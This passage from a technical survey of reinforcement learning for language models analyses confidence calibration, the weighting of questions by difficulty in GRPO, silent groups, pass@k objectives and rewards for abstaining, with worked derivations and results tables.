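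Across four models and three datasets, training reduced the Brier score by 20% to 60%. Part of this reduction comes from matching the average pass rate. Compared with Platt scaling, which rescales the untrained confidence to fit the same labels, the reduction was 5% to 28%. AUROC rose by up to 0.16. The answering model did not change, so its accuracy on the full set stayed the same, but the more accurate confidence estimates helped in choosing which questions to answer. On the medical exam cases, accuracy on the 30% of questions with the highest confidence rose from 77.8% to 84.2%.

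Ten attempts are far too few to measure one question's pass rate precisely, but they were enough to compare methods here. Because the labels have sampling error, even a perfect predictor would have an expected Brier score of p(1 − p)/10 on a question with pass rate p. Li, Shung and Stadie estimated that this averages 0.003 to 0.008, depending on the dataset. The trained models' scores were more than 13 times as high, so noise in the labels explains only a small part of their error.

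### Agents that predict failure partway through

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied single-outcome labels to tasks with many steps. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model attempted each household task six times in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At each step, it stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed, and the final outcome served as the label for every step. Four versions of the reward combined a form of squared error with a small bonus to stop the confidences from collapsing to the same value or to the extremes.

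The calibration error over all steps fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12. Much of that improvement was just the model learning how often it fails. Successful attempts were shorter than failed ones, so they accounted for only 5.7% of steps. The model's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A model that stated 5.7% at every step would have had almost no calibration error.

The other measures improved less. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The overall success rate stayed near 20%.

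Hathidara tested what the model had learned by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. The AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no clear improvement. The model had become better at recognising tasks it would fail, but not at telling which attempt at a task was going badly. So even single-outcome labels, which do distinguish between attempts, mainly taught the model question-level confidence. In a second simulation, TextWorld, the model did get better at comparing attempts during the first few steps.

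In an earlier experiment on recorded attempts at online shopping, absolute error gave an AUROC of 0.84, squared error 0.86 and a logarithmic score 0.83. These differences could be due to chance. The results are consistent with the derivation above, because absolute error can push confidences towards 0 and 1 without changing their order, and AUROC depends only on that order.

### New kinds of question

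Kadavath and colleagues' models had trouble estimating their chance of success on tasks outside their training. After training on trivia alone, the 52-billion-parameter model predicted a low chance of success on nearly every example in LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training fixed this. On school mathematics, which was still not part of the training, the broader training improved calibration but made the model overconfident instead of underconfident.

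Reinforcement learning can reduce these errors but has not removed them. On six datasets unlike the training questions, the model trained with RLCR had an average calibration error of 21 points, compared with 40 for the untrained model and 46 after ordinary reinforcement learning. The RLCR model still gave high confidence to contradictory answers. If a question has one correct answer, the confidences in different answers should add up to at most 100%, but on unfamiliar datasets they often added up to more.

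Li, Wu and colleagues used only mathematics for training. A 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error fell from 66 points to 14 on factual questions, but only from 30 to 28 on programming. Finlay and colleagues' hardest test was SimpleQA, on which their models answered only about 5% of questions correctly.

Training on one task can help a model's stated confidences rank questions in another task by its chance of success, even if the percentages themselves become less accurate. Li, Shung and Stadie trained a model on medical exam cases, where its pass rate averaged 50%, and tested it on hospital admissions with four possible diagnoses, where the average was 81%. AUROC, which measures the ranking, rose from 0.69 to 0.75, but the Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. The confidences could still help decide which cases to send to a doctor first, but the percentages would need recalibrating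 on graded examples from the new task.

### After the model changes

A model's stated confidence is calibrated only for the version of the model that produced the training labels. If a model learns to state 25% on a type of question and later training raises its pass rate to 60%, its stated confidence is 35 points too low until it learns to state the new rate. Training for correctness alone can also make a model overconfident. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, GRPO raised the average probability the model assigned to its own responses from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence on AIME 2024 grew.

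Training the confidence and the answers together avoids most of this, because the current model produces both the stated confidence and its label. When Ma and colleagues trained the confidence on attempts that did not come from the current model, the calibration error rose from 12.8 to 22.3 points, and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3%.

One model can be trained to predict another model's success. Li, Shung and Stadie trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the pass rates of Kimi K2.6, a model from another company. It did so as accurately as Kimi K2.6 trained on its own pass rates, which suggests that this kind of confidence depends more on the question and the evidence than on information about a model's abilities that only that model has. The predictor still needs training data from the model whose success it predicts, because pass rates differ between models. On the factual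 questions, Kimi K2.6 had an average pass rate of 43% and a smaller Qwen model had 25%, so a predictor perfectly calibrated for one would be wrong by 18 points on average for the other.

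## How group-relative training uses the pass rate

In group-relative training, the observed pass rate also determines how strongly each question changes the model. Questions with half their attempts correct change it most, and questions with all attempts correct or all wrong contribute nothing. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault and, if so, what to do about it.

### Right attempts against wrong ones

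For each attempt i, let sᵢ be the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make that attempt more likely (the gradient of the logarithm of its probability). If we leave aside clipping, the penalty for drifting from the reference model and any adjustment for length, a question's update is the average of each attempt's advantage times its direction:

update = (1/G) × sum of Aᵢsᵢ

After centring, a correct attempt has an advantage of 1 − p̂ and a wrong one has −p̂. Write s₊ for the average direction of the correct attempts and s₋ for that of the wrong ones. Correct attempts make up a share p̂ of the group, so

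update = p̂(1 − p̂)s₊ − (1 − p̂)p̂s₋ = p̂(1 − p̂) × (s₊ − s₋)

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, √(p̂(1 − p̂)), which leaves

update = √(p̂(1 − p̂)) × (s₊ − s₋)

Both versions move the model towards its correct attempts and away from its wrong ones, and differ only in the multiplier. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* calls the second formula the group-standard-deviation identity, because the standard deviation that GRPO divides by is also the multiplier of the update.

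| Correct in eight | multiplier after centring | multiplier after GRPO's division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.188 | 0.433 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.234 | 0.484 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

In the running example, two correct and six wrong attempts form 12 right-wrong pairs, and 12/64 gives the 0.188 in the table. An even split forms 16 pairs, the most possible. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the multipliers more equal across groups. A group with one success gets 44% of an evenly split group's multiplier after centring alone, and 66% after the division by the standard deviation.

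A single attempt can still get a very large weight in a lopsided group. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* gives the example of one success in 16 attempts, which receives an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, compared with 1 for each success in an even group. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because it limits changes in token probabilities, not the advantage. The group's multiplier is only 0.24, about half that of an even group, but most of the group's effect on the update comes from one attempt, which may have been a lucky guess.

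The size of the update depends on both the multiplier and the length of the contrast s₊ − s₋, which varies between questions, though *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* sometimes describes the multiplier alone as the size.

### How much each question counts

To see what the updates achieve on average, we need the average contrast. The true pass rate p is the sum of the probabilities of all correct attempts. Write ∇p for its gradient, the direction that raises p fastest. Differentiating the sum shows that the average direction of correct attempts is ∇p/p. Averaged over all attempts, the directions cancel out, because probabilities always add up to 1, so wrong attempts have an average direction of −∇p/(1 − p). Therefore

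average of (s₊ − s₋) = ∇p/p + ∇p/(1 − p) = ∇p/(p(1 − p))

In a very large group, p̂ is practically equal to p. The centred update is then ∇p on average, so training raises the plain pass rate. With GRPO's division, it is

∇p/√(p(1 − p))

This is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p), a result that *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) credits to Davis and Recht. GRPO therefore maximises the average of this function over the questions, not the average of p. Raising a pass rate from 0.01 to 0.05 improves the objective about three times as much as raising one from 0.50 to 0.54, although both are gains of four percentage points.

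The factor 1/√(p(1 − p)) weights questions by difficulty. It equals 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. Zichen Liu and colleagues, who introduced Dr. GRPO in 2025, called this a question-level difficulty bias and removed the division so that a one-point improvement counts the same on every question.

With real group sizes, the weighting is much milder. The average of p̂(1 − p̂) over groups of size G is p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G, so centring alone gives every question a weight of (G − 1)/G. For GRPO, averaging √(p̂(1 − p̂)) over the binomial distribution gives these weights on ∇p:

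| True pass rate p | centring only, G = 8 | GRPO, G = 8 | GRPO, very large groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.875 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.875 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.875 | 2.47 | 4.59 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.875 | 2.61 | 10.05 |

With groups of eight, the weight never exceeds √7, or about 2.65, so a hard question counts at most 43% more per point of improvement than one at p = 0.5. A hard question usually produces no successes in eight attempts and then has no effect, which offsets most of the extra weight it gets when a success occurs. GRPO's average update reaches 95% of its large-group strength with groups of 11 attempts at p = 0.5 and 69 attempts at p = 0.05.

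*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimates the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, each attempted 64 times by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In the large-group limit, problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 would receive 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%.

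These shares assume that each problem has its own single parameter, so the contrast has the same length for every problem. After the same simulation trained 6,000 such problems for 150 steps, the hardest quarter had an average pass rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Part of this difference may come from step size, since GRPO's update is at least twice as large in every mixed group at the same learning rate. Unlike the simulation, a language model shares parameters between questions, so learning one can help or harm another.

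### How often a group is silent

A group is silent if all G attempts succeed, which has probability pᴳ, or if all fail, which has probability (1 − p)ᴳ. The two events can't both happen, so

chance of a silent group = pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

| True pass rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 10% | 1.0% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
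| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

For the pass rates in Big-Math, the formula predicts that 44% of groups of eight are silent. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gives 43%. The predicted share falls to 32% for groups of 16 and 17% for groups of 64.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* describes 11.2% of the Big-Math problems as giving no signal at any group size, because the model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and passed all 64 on another 7.2%. The data don't establish this, because a problem with no successes in 64 attempts could still have a pass rate of up to 4.6%, by the same 95% bound. Larger groups would therefore get a signal from some of these problems.

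The average pass rate alone gives far too low an estimate of the share of silent groups. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on school-level mathematics with groups of four. If every question had a pass rate of 0.25, about the model's accuracy before training, 32% of groups would be silent. In one logged run of 800 groups, 69% were silent, with 55% all wrong and 14% all right. The formula is convex in p, so a mixture of very easy and very hard questions produces more silent groups than the same number of questions all at the average pass rate.

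They also report a silent share of 90% for groups of two, which seems too high. In their data, 57.5% of questions had an observed pass rate of 0, 22.5% had a rate of 1, and the average was 32.5%. Two attempts per question would give exactly these figures if the other 20% of questions had one success and one failure. In that case, only 80% of the groups were silent. Applying the formula to the noisy observed rates counts half of the remaining 20% as silent too, which would explain the 90%.

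Silent groups usually become more common as training succeeds, because the model gets all its attempts right on more questions. A method called DAPO discards silent groups and samples more groups to fill the batch. In the simulation with 6,000 problems, this method learned fastest but required 3.5 times as many attempts. Choosing better questions beforehand can avoid some of the extra attempts. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the penalty for drifting from the reference model remains when the advantages are zero, so a silent group may still change the model a little.

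### The argument that the advantage is biased

Yang and colleagues argue that silent groups also distort the groups that remain. Their argument has four steps.

1. The ideal advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the true pass rate p.
2. Silent groups produce no update, so only mixed groups matter for learning.
3. Among mixed groups, the observed pass rate is wrong on average. On a hard question most silent groups are all wrong, and leaving out these zeros raises the average of the rest.
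4. The baseline is therefore too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, so the advantages are too low on hard questions and too high on easy ones.

The size of the error follows from the binomial distribution. Leaving out the all-correct groups removes pᴳ from the average of p̂, and dividing by the chance of a mixed group gives

average of p̂ in mixed groups = (p − pᴳ)/(1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ)

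At p = 0.1 with groups of eight, the baseline is 0.1/0.570, or 0.176, which is more than 75% above the true pass rate. At p = 0.9 it is 0.824, which is too low, and at p = 0.5 it is correct.

The average error is at most 1/G, and at any fixed pass rate strictly between 0 and 1 it shrinks exponentially as the group grows. But for very hard questions, with p below 1/8, the baseline is too high in every mixed group of eight, because the observed pass rate in such a group is at least 1/8. If pass rates below 0.25 are all equally likely, the baseline is too high in 78% of cases for groups of eight.

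Yang and colleagues conclude that models learn too little from hard questions and too much from easy ones. Their correction, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate C of the model's average accuracy over recent batches. It multiplies each advantage by

λ × e^(±|p̂ − C|)

where λ is a constant. The sign in the exponent is positive for correct attempts at questions harder than C and for wrong attempts at questions easier than C, and negative for the others. Suppose C is 0.5 and λ is 1. In the running example, p̂ is 0.25, so the centred advantage of a correct attempt rises from 0.75 to 0.96, and that of a wrong attempt shrinks from −0.25 to −0.19.

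They trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using GRPO and two variants, GSPO and DAPO. HA-DW raised the average score on five mathematics tests in all nine combinations, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. These are the results for GRPO:

| Model | Mathematics: GRPO | Mathematics: with HA-DW | Programming: GRPO | Programming: with HA-DW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
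| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 | 48.7 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 | 52.5 | 72.2 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 48.4 |

On MATH-500, the 4-billion-parameter model's gain came almost entirely from the hard problems, where it scored 3.4 points higher. Replacing the running estimate C with a fixed value of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 kept more than half of the average gain in mathematics.

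### Whether there is a bias to remove

The arithmetic for mixed groups is correct, but it doesn't follow that training is biased. The centred update can be rewritten by comparing each attempt with the average of the other attempts only:

rᵢ − r̄ = ((G − 1)/G) × (rᵢ − mean reward of the others)

Because the attempts are independent, subtracting the mean reward of the other attempts from the reward of attempt i doesn't change the average update. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) uses this identity to show that centring without division is unbiased up to a constant. Over all groups, including silent ones, the average update is exactly (G − 1)/G times the true gradient, for every p. With groups of eight, the factor is 7/8, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

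The two results fit together once we count the zeros. At p = 0.1 with groups of eight, the average advantages are:

| Attempt | ideal | in mixed groups | over all groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| correct | +0.9 | +0.788 | +0.788 |
| wrong | −0.1 | −0.168 | −0.088 |

A wrong attempt in a mixed group gets too large a penalty, but the 48% of wrong attempts in silent groups get none. Across all groups, both averages are exactly 7/8 of the ideal.

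The conclusion that the model learns too little from hard questions doesn't hold for the centred update, even among mixed groups. All of the average update comes from mixed groups, which make up 57% of groups at p = 0.1, so their average update is 0.875/0.570, or 1.54, times the true gradient. Correct attempts get a somewhat smaller advantage in these groups, but they make up 17.6% of attempts instead of 10%, which has a larger effect.

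Leaving out silent groups changes the relative weights of questions only if the trainer resamples the same question until its results are mixed. In that case, a question with p = 0.1 gets a weight of 1.54 and one with p = 0.5 gets 0.88, so the harder question gains relative weight. If the trainer instead replaces silent groups with groups from other questions, the relative weights don't change.

There seems to be no published rebuttal devoted to the paper, but Yang and colleagues concede the main point in a revised version, which states that the error averages zero over all groups and describes the bias as conditional on mixed results. Zhou and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion about GRPO. They show that its update is a U-statistic, a type of average over pairs of observations, and that as groups grow it performs as well as a method that knows the true expected reward. This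 result concerns large groups, so it doesn't show how well groups of eight work. The exact calculation above settles whether the centred update is biased.

HA-DW is therefore better understood as a change of objective. Any rule whose weights depend only on the reward and the group's count of successes produces an average update of the form

f(p) × ∇p

because correct attempts have an average direction of ∇p/p and wrong ones −∇p/(1 − p). Such a rule can't correct the average direction for a question, which already points towards a higher pass rate. It can only change f, the question's weight. With C = 0.5, λ = 1 and groups of eight, applying HA-DW to centred advantages raises the weight by 29% at p = 0.1, by 1% at p = 0.5 and again by 29% at p = 0.9. Despite its stated purpose, it strengthens the average update from easy questions as well as hard ones, because at p = 0.9 it amplifies the rare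 wrong attempts, which contribute most of the update.

Yang and colleagues also prove that HA-DW brings advantages closer to their ideal values if λ lies within certain ranges. These ranges depend on the question and on whether the attempt was right, but training uses a single λ. The improved test scores show that the new weights helped in these experiments. They are not evidence of a bias, because a useful change in difficulty weighting would produce the same improvement without one.

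The best weighting has to be found by experiment, and *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the opposite weighting. It reduces the weight of correct attempts on both very hard and very easy questions, partly because models can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. The cut-off for hard questions is the pass rate p that solves the silent-group formula (1 − p)ᴳ = τ, where τ is the tolerated chance of a silent group. With groups of eight and τ = 0.5, a question would count as hard below a pass rate of 8.3%. Because 8 or 16 attempts give a noisy estimate, *DRIFT* averages each new pass rate with the question's earlier ones.

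DRIFT averaged 79.5% on five tests of science and tool use, 9.5 points more than GRPO. It also has the model learn from its own earlier solutions, among other changes, so this comparison can't show how much the weighting contributed.

### A fixed reference instead of the group mean

Nie and colleagues remove silent groups in a simpler way. They give every correct attempt an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1:

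A = 2r − 1

This is the same as subtracting a fixed baseline of 0.5 and doubling the result. A group of eight failures now discourages all eight attempts. They prove that this helps on average. Each wrong attempt contributes −1 times its average direction of −∇p/(1 − p), and the chance that all G attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴳ, so all-wrong groups contribute

(1 − p)ᴳ⁻¹ × ∇p

This is 1/G times the gradient of pass@G, so discouraging the failures in all-wrong groups raises the chance of at least one success in G attempts if p is above zero.

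The experiment used groups of four and 200 updates, with seven runs per method. The paper calls the baseline DrGRPO, but it divides by the standard deviation, so it corresponds to ordinary GRPO here.

| Test on school-level mathematics | GRPO | fixed reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups of four, average accuracy | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| Groups of four, range over runs | 26.5–30.6% | 64.6–90.1% |
| Groups of eight, average accuracy | 81.7% | 85.8% |

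The model scored 25.5% before training, so GRPO with groups of four had barely improved it. Doubling the group size removed most of the difference between the methods, as one would expect if the problem was groups that gave no training signal.

But the 45-point gap probably has more to do with the test conditions than with mathematical ability. In a separate evaluation with up to 512 tokens per answer, the *untrained* model got 81.4% of single attempts right on 200 questions from the same test set. The model trained with GRPO got 85.3% and the one trained with the fixed reference got 93.2%, a difference of about 8 points. Training had cut answers off at 256 tokens, so much of what the model learned with the fixed reference may have been to finish in time or to write the answer in the expected format. The fixed reference discourages every attempt in an all-wrong group, which is a quick way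 to remove a fault that all the attempts share.

The average update doesn't explain the gap either. Under the fixed reference it is

p × (+1) × ∇p/p + (1 − p) × (−1) × (−∇p/(1 − p)) = 2∇p

This is the same objective as Dr. GRPO's, with a larger step. At p = 0.25 and groups of four, GRPO's average update, including silent groups, is 1.425∇p. Nie and colleagues also tested a signed advantage that gives attempts in silent groups a quarter of the weight the fixed reference gives them. Its average update is smaller than GRPO's, at 1.016∇p, but it reached 45.9% accuracy. They conclude that getting some signal from every group is what matters.

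That may be true of very small batches. Their runs used only four groups per update, and if 69% of groups give no training signal, all four give none in about 23% of updates. With the 256 questions per update that Okonkwo and colleagues used, this would practically never happen.

The fixed reference also makes updates noisier. A baseline near the true pass rate keeps most advantages small on very hard and very easy questions, but a baseline of 0.5 does not. The average squared distance between reward and baseline is 0.25 with the fixed reference, while with a baseline of p it is 0.09 at p = 0.1 and 0.01 at p = 0.01. When the model almost never solves a question, nearly all of the update with the fixed reference is noise from discouraging whichever wrong answers were sampled.

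This may be why results varied so much between runs. With groups of four, the standard deviation was 8.6 points for the fixed reference and 1.2 for GRPO. On the harder MATH-500 problems with groups of eight, the fixed reference scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2% in three runs, an average of 29.3%, compared with 32.3% for GRPO. A weaker model with 2 billion parameters didn't improve. Nie and colleagues didn't compare their method with DAPO, which removes silent groups while keeping the group baseline.

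### Rewarding a set of attempts jointly

Walder and Karkhanis change the objective openly, from the pass rate to pass@k. For one question, the gradient is

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × ∇p

This is another difficulty weight. At k = 8 it is 7.5 for p = 0.01, 3.8 for p = 0.1 and 0.06 for p = 0.5. GRPO's division raises the weight of very easy and very hard questions equally, but pass@k training gives almost no weight to questions the model solves at least half the time.

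Their method, Pass@K Policy Optimization, estimates this gradient from n attempts, where n is at least k. Like the unbiased pass@k estimator, it averages over every set of k of these attempts, and an attempt's reward depends on how many of its sets contain a correct one. If c attempts are correct,

reward of a correct attempt = k/n

reward of a wrong attempt = (k/n) × [1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1)/C(n − 1, k − 1)]

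The term in brackets is the fraction of sets containing a given wrong attempt that also contain a correct one. In the running example with k = 4, a correct attempt gets 0.5 and a wrong one gets 0.5 × (1 − 10/35) = 0.357. Wrong attempts get credit because trying something different does little harm when another attempt in the set succeeds.

These rewards are unbiased but noisy, so a baseline is useful. However, subtracting the usual baseline, the average reward of the other attempts, introduces a bias here. Each attempt's new reward depends on all the other attempts, so that average is no longer independent of attempt i.

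Walder and Karkhanis solve this by comparing each set with the same set minus the attempt in question. With right-or-wrong marking, a wrong attempt then gets 0, and a correct attempt gets credit only for the sets in which every other attempt is wrong:

credit of a correct attempt = C(n − c, k − 1)/C(n, k)

| Correct in eight (k = 4) | first version: correct | first version: wrong | with baseline: correct | with baseline: wrong |
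| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.214 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.286 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.443 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is still zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. This method also removes the training signal from some easier questions, since six successes in eight attempts now earn no credit.

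*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that the same difficulty with baselines arises for other rewards that depend on the rest of the group. For each attempt, it proposes recomputing the other attempts' rewards as if that attempt had not been made, and using the recomputed rewards in the baseline. The difference between the original and recomputed rewards measures how the attempt affected the others' rewards.

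Walder and Karkhanis trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with 16 attempts per question. Each result below is the average of three runs on new questions.

| Test and model | pass@1, trained with k = 1 | pass@1, trained with k = 8 | pass@16, trained with k = 1 | pass@16, trained with k = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, Gemma 2 | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
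| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Programming, Gemma 2 | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Programming, Llama 3.1 | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |

Training for pass@8 raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by 2 to 4 points. For a single question, the gradients of pass@1 and pass@8 both point along ∇p, so the two objectives never conflict. Pass@1 drops because questions share the model's parameters, and pass@8 training gives little weight to questions the model already solves fairly often.

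Starting with k = 8 and switching to k = 1 after 1,500 updates avoided the loss. The final model matched the ordinarily trained model on pass@1 and did better at every larger k tested.

On the easier public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract visual reasoning, training for pass@8 gave a higher pass@1 than ordinary training, which stalled. The Gemma model reached a pass@1 of 26.7% on new puzzles when trained for pass@8, compared with 2.0% with ordinary training. Over the whole of training, it solved 84% of the training puzzles at least once with k = 8 and 12% with k = 1. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to better exploration. The difficulty weights could explain how this happens. Once the model solves a few puzzles regularly, pass@8 training stops reinforcing them and leaves more of each update to the puzzles it has rarely solved.

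## Rewarding a model for declining when its group fails

Under a 0/1 reward, "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer. A guess is sometimes right, so training pushes the model to guess. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *ECHOSPEC*, measured this effect in Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. When they removed the passages that contained the answer, the model abstained on 47% of questions before this training and on 3% to 14%, depending on the run, after 100 updates with a reward for exact matches only.

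The obvious remedy is to give the model a separate reward for declining to answer. Researchers disagree about whether that reward should be constant or depend on the results of the other attempts in the group.

### A fixed reward for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Once a model can abstain, its pass rate depends partly on how often it answers at all, so from here on p means the chance that an attempt is right if the model answers. Answering then has an expected reward of

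p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Abstaining earns 0, so it is the better choice when p is below 0.5. If a wrong answer costs L instead of 1, answering pays when

p > L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 0.1 puts the threshold at 9%, and a penalty of 3 puts it at 75%.

Although the reward for an abstention is fixed, its advantage depends on the group and is positive whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. In a group of eight attempts with one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions, the mean reward is −4/8 = −0.5 and the standard deviation is √0.5 = 0.707. GRPO gives the right answer an advantage of 1.5/0.707 = +2.12, each wrong answer −0.71 and each abstention +0.71. With five right answers and one wrong, each abstention would get −0.71.

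Wei and colleagues say abstention is penalised in groups with abstentions and at least one right answer, and it did become rarer in such groups during their training. The example above is an exception, since one right answer isn't enough to outweigh five wrong ones.

The experiments tested two models on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives averages over the four sets. The right-or-wrong reward treats abstentions as wrong.

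| Model and setting | Untrained: right / wrong | Right-or-wrong reward: right / wrong | TruthRL: right / wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 22.7% / 61.4% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.6% / 46.5% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 37.7% / 54.1% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% |

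TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half in every row. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, it also lowered the share of right answers by 6 to 10 points. That loss is the main argument for making the reward depend on the group, so that the model abstains only on questions it can't solve.

### Three rewards that depend on the group

Peng and colleagues, who built the UnsolvableQA dataset of solvable and contradictory problems, call their training method UnsolvableRL. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A refusal ("beyond my capabilities") earns

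λ(τ − β)

where β is the share of the whole group that is right, τ is a target accuracy and λ is a constant. In the group above, β is 1/8. With τ = 0.4 and λ = 1, a refusal earns 0.275.

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks only whether any of 16 attempts is right. If none is, "I don't know" earns +1. If at least one is, "I don't know" earns −1 and each right answer gets an extra +1. This reward has a weight of 4 and ordinary correctness has a weight of 8, so a right answer is worth 12, a wrong one 0, and an abstention +4 or −4, not counting separate rewards for format and for judging a draft answer correctly. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule, with +1 for right answers, −1 for wrong ones, and +1 or −1 for abstentions.

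Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, start from what an abstention saves and what it gives up. It avoids a loss of 1 with probability 1 − p and forgoes a gain of 1 with probability p, so they set its reward to

1 − 2p̂

Here p̂ is the share of right answers among the attempts that answered. In the example it is 1/6, so the reward is 0.67. Their reward has the same threshold of 0.5 for every question, which is what they object to in the fixed reward. Answering earns 2p − 1 and abstaining earns 1 − 2p, which are equal at p = 0.5. Compared with the fixed reward, theirs doubles the difference between answering and abstaining but doesn't change which is better.

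The rules are easier to compare on a common scale, with wrong answers at 0 and right answers at 1. Subtracting the group mean cancels any constant added to every reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any common factor, so if a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, the advantages depend only on where abstention lies on this scale. The table applies each rule to the same group of eight, with λ = 1 for UnsolvableRL and only the correctness and abstention rewards for REIN.

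| Reward | Abstention on the 0-to-1 scale | Advantage: right | Advantage: each wrong | Advantage: each abstention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthRL | 0.50 | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| UnsolvableRL, τ = 0.4 | 0.28 | +2.47 | −0.59 | +0.25 |
| UnsolvableRL, τ = 1 | 0.88 | +1.47 | −0.77 | +1.19 |
| REIN | −0.33 | +2.47 | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| KARL | 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1 − 2p̂ as an ordinary reward | 0.83 | +1.54 | −0.77 | +1.15 |

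REIN and KARL discourage the two abstentions because one attempt succeeded, while the other rules encourage them. REIN ranks a wrong answer above an abstention here, so a single lucky success makes guessing a better choice than abstaining.

If no attempt is right, the rewards take only two values, and the division removes the last difference between the rules. With w wrong answers and a abstentions, every rule in the table gives

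advantage of an abstention = +√(w/a)

advantage of a wrong answer = −√(a/w)

In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, each wrong answer gets a normalized reward of −0.58 and each abstention gets +1.73, whether abstentions earned 0, 1 or 4. The rules therefore differ in effect only in groups with at least one right answer. Gao and colleagues found that, among the groups that could affect abstention, those with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common, so much of the push towards abstaining is the same under all these rewards.

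### Raising one reward lowers another advantage

The last row of the table shows a side effect of using 1 − 2p̂ as an ordinary reward. Raising the reward for the two abstentions from 0 to 0.67 lifts the group mean from −0.5 to −0.33. It also raises the standard deviation from 0.707 to 0.866. The advantage of the right answer becomes

(1 + 0.33)/0.866 = 1.54

instead of 2.12, a drop of 27%, although its own reward is still 1. Pan and colleagues call this the coupling problem. It weakens the signal from rare successes on hard questions.

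After 20 updates, this version had an average accuracy of 66.3%, compared with 67.1% for TruthRL's fixed reward. Its abstention F1, which combines the share of abstentions that are justified with the share of unanswerable questions the model declines, was 72.6%, compared with 72.5%. Each method had the higher F1 on 13 datasets. With one run per method, these differences are too small to show that coupling does any harm in practice.

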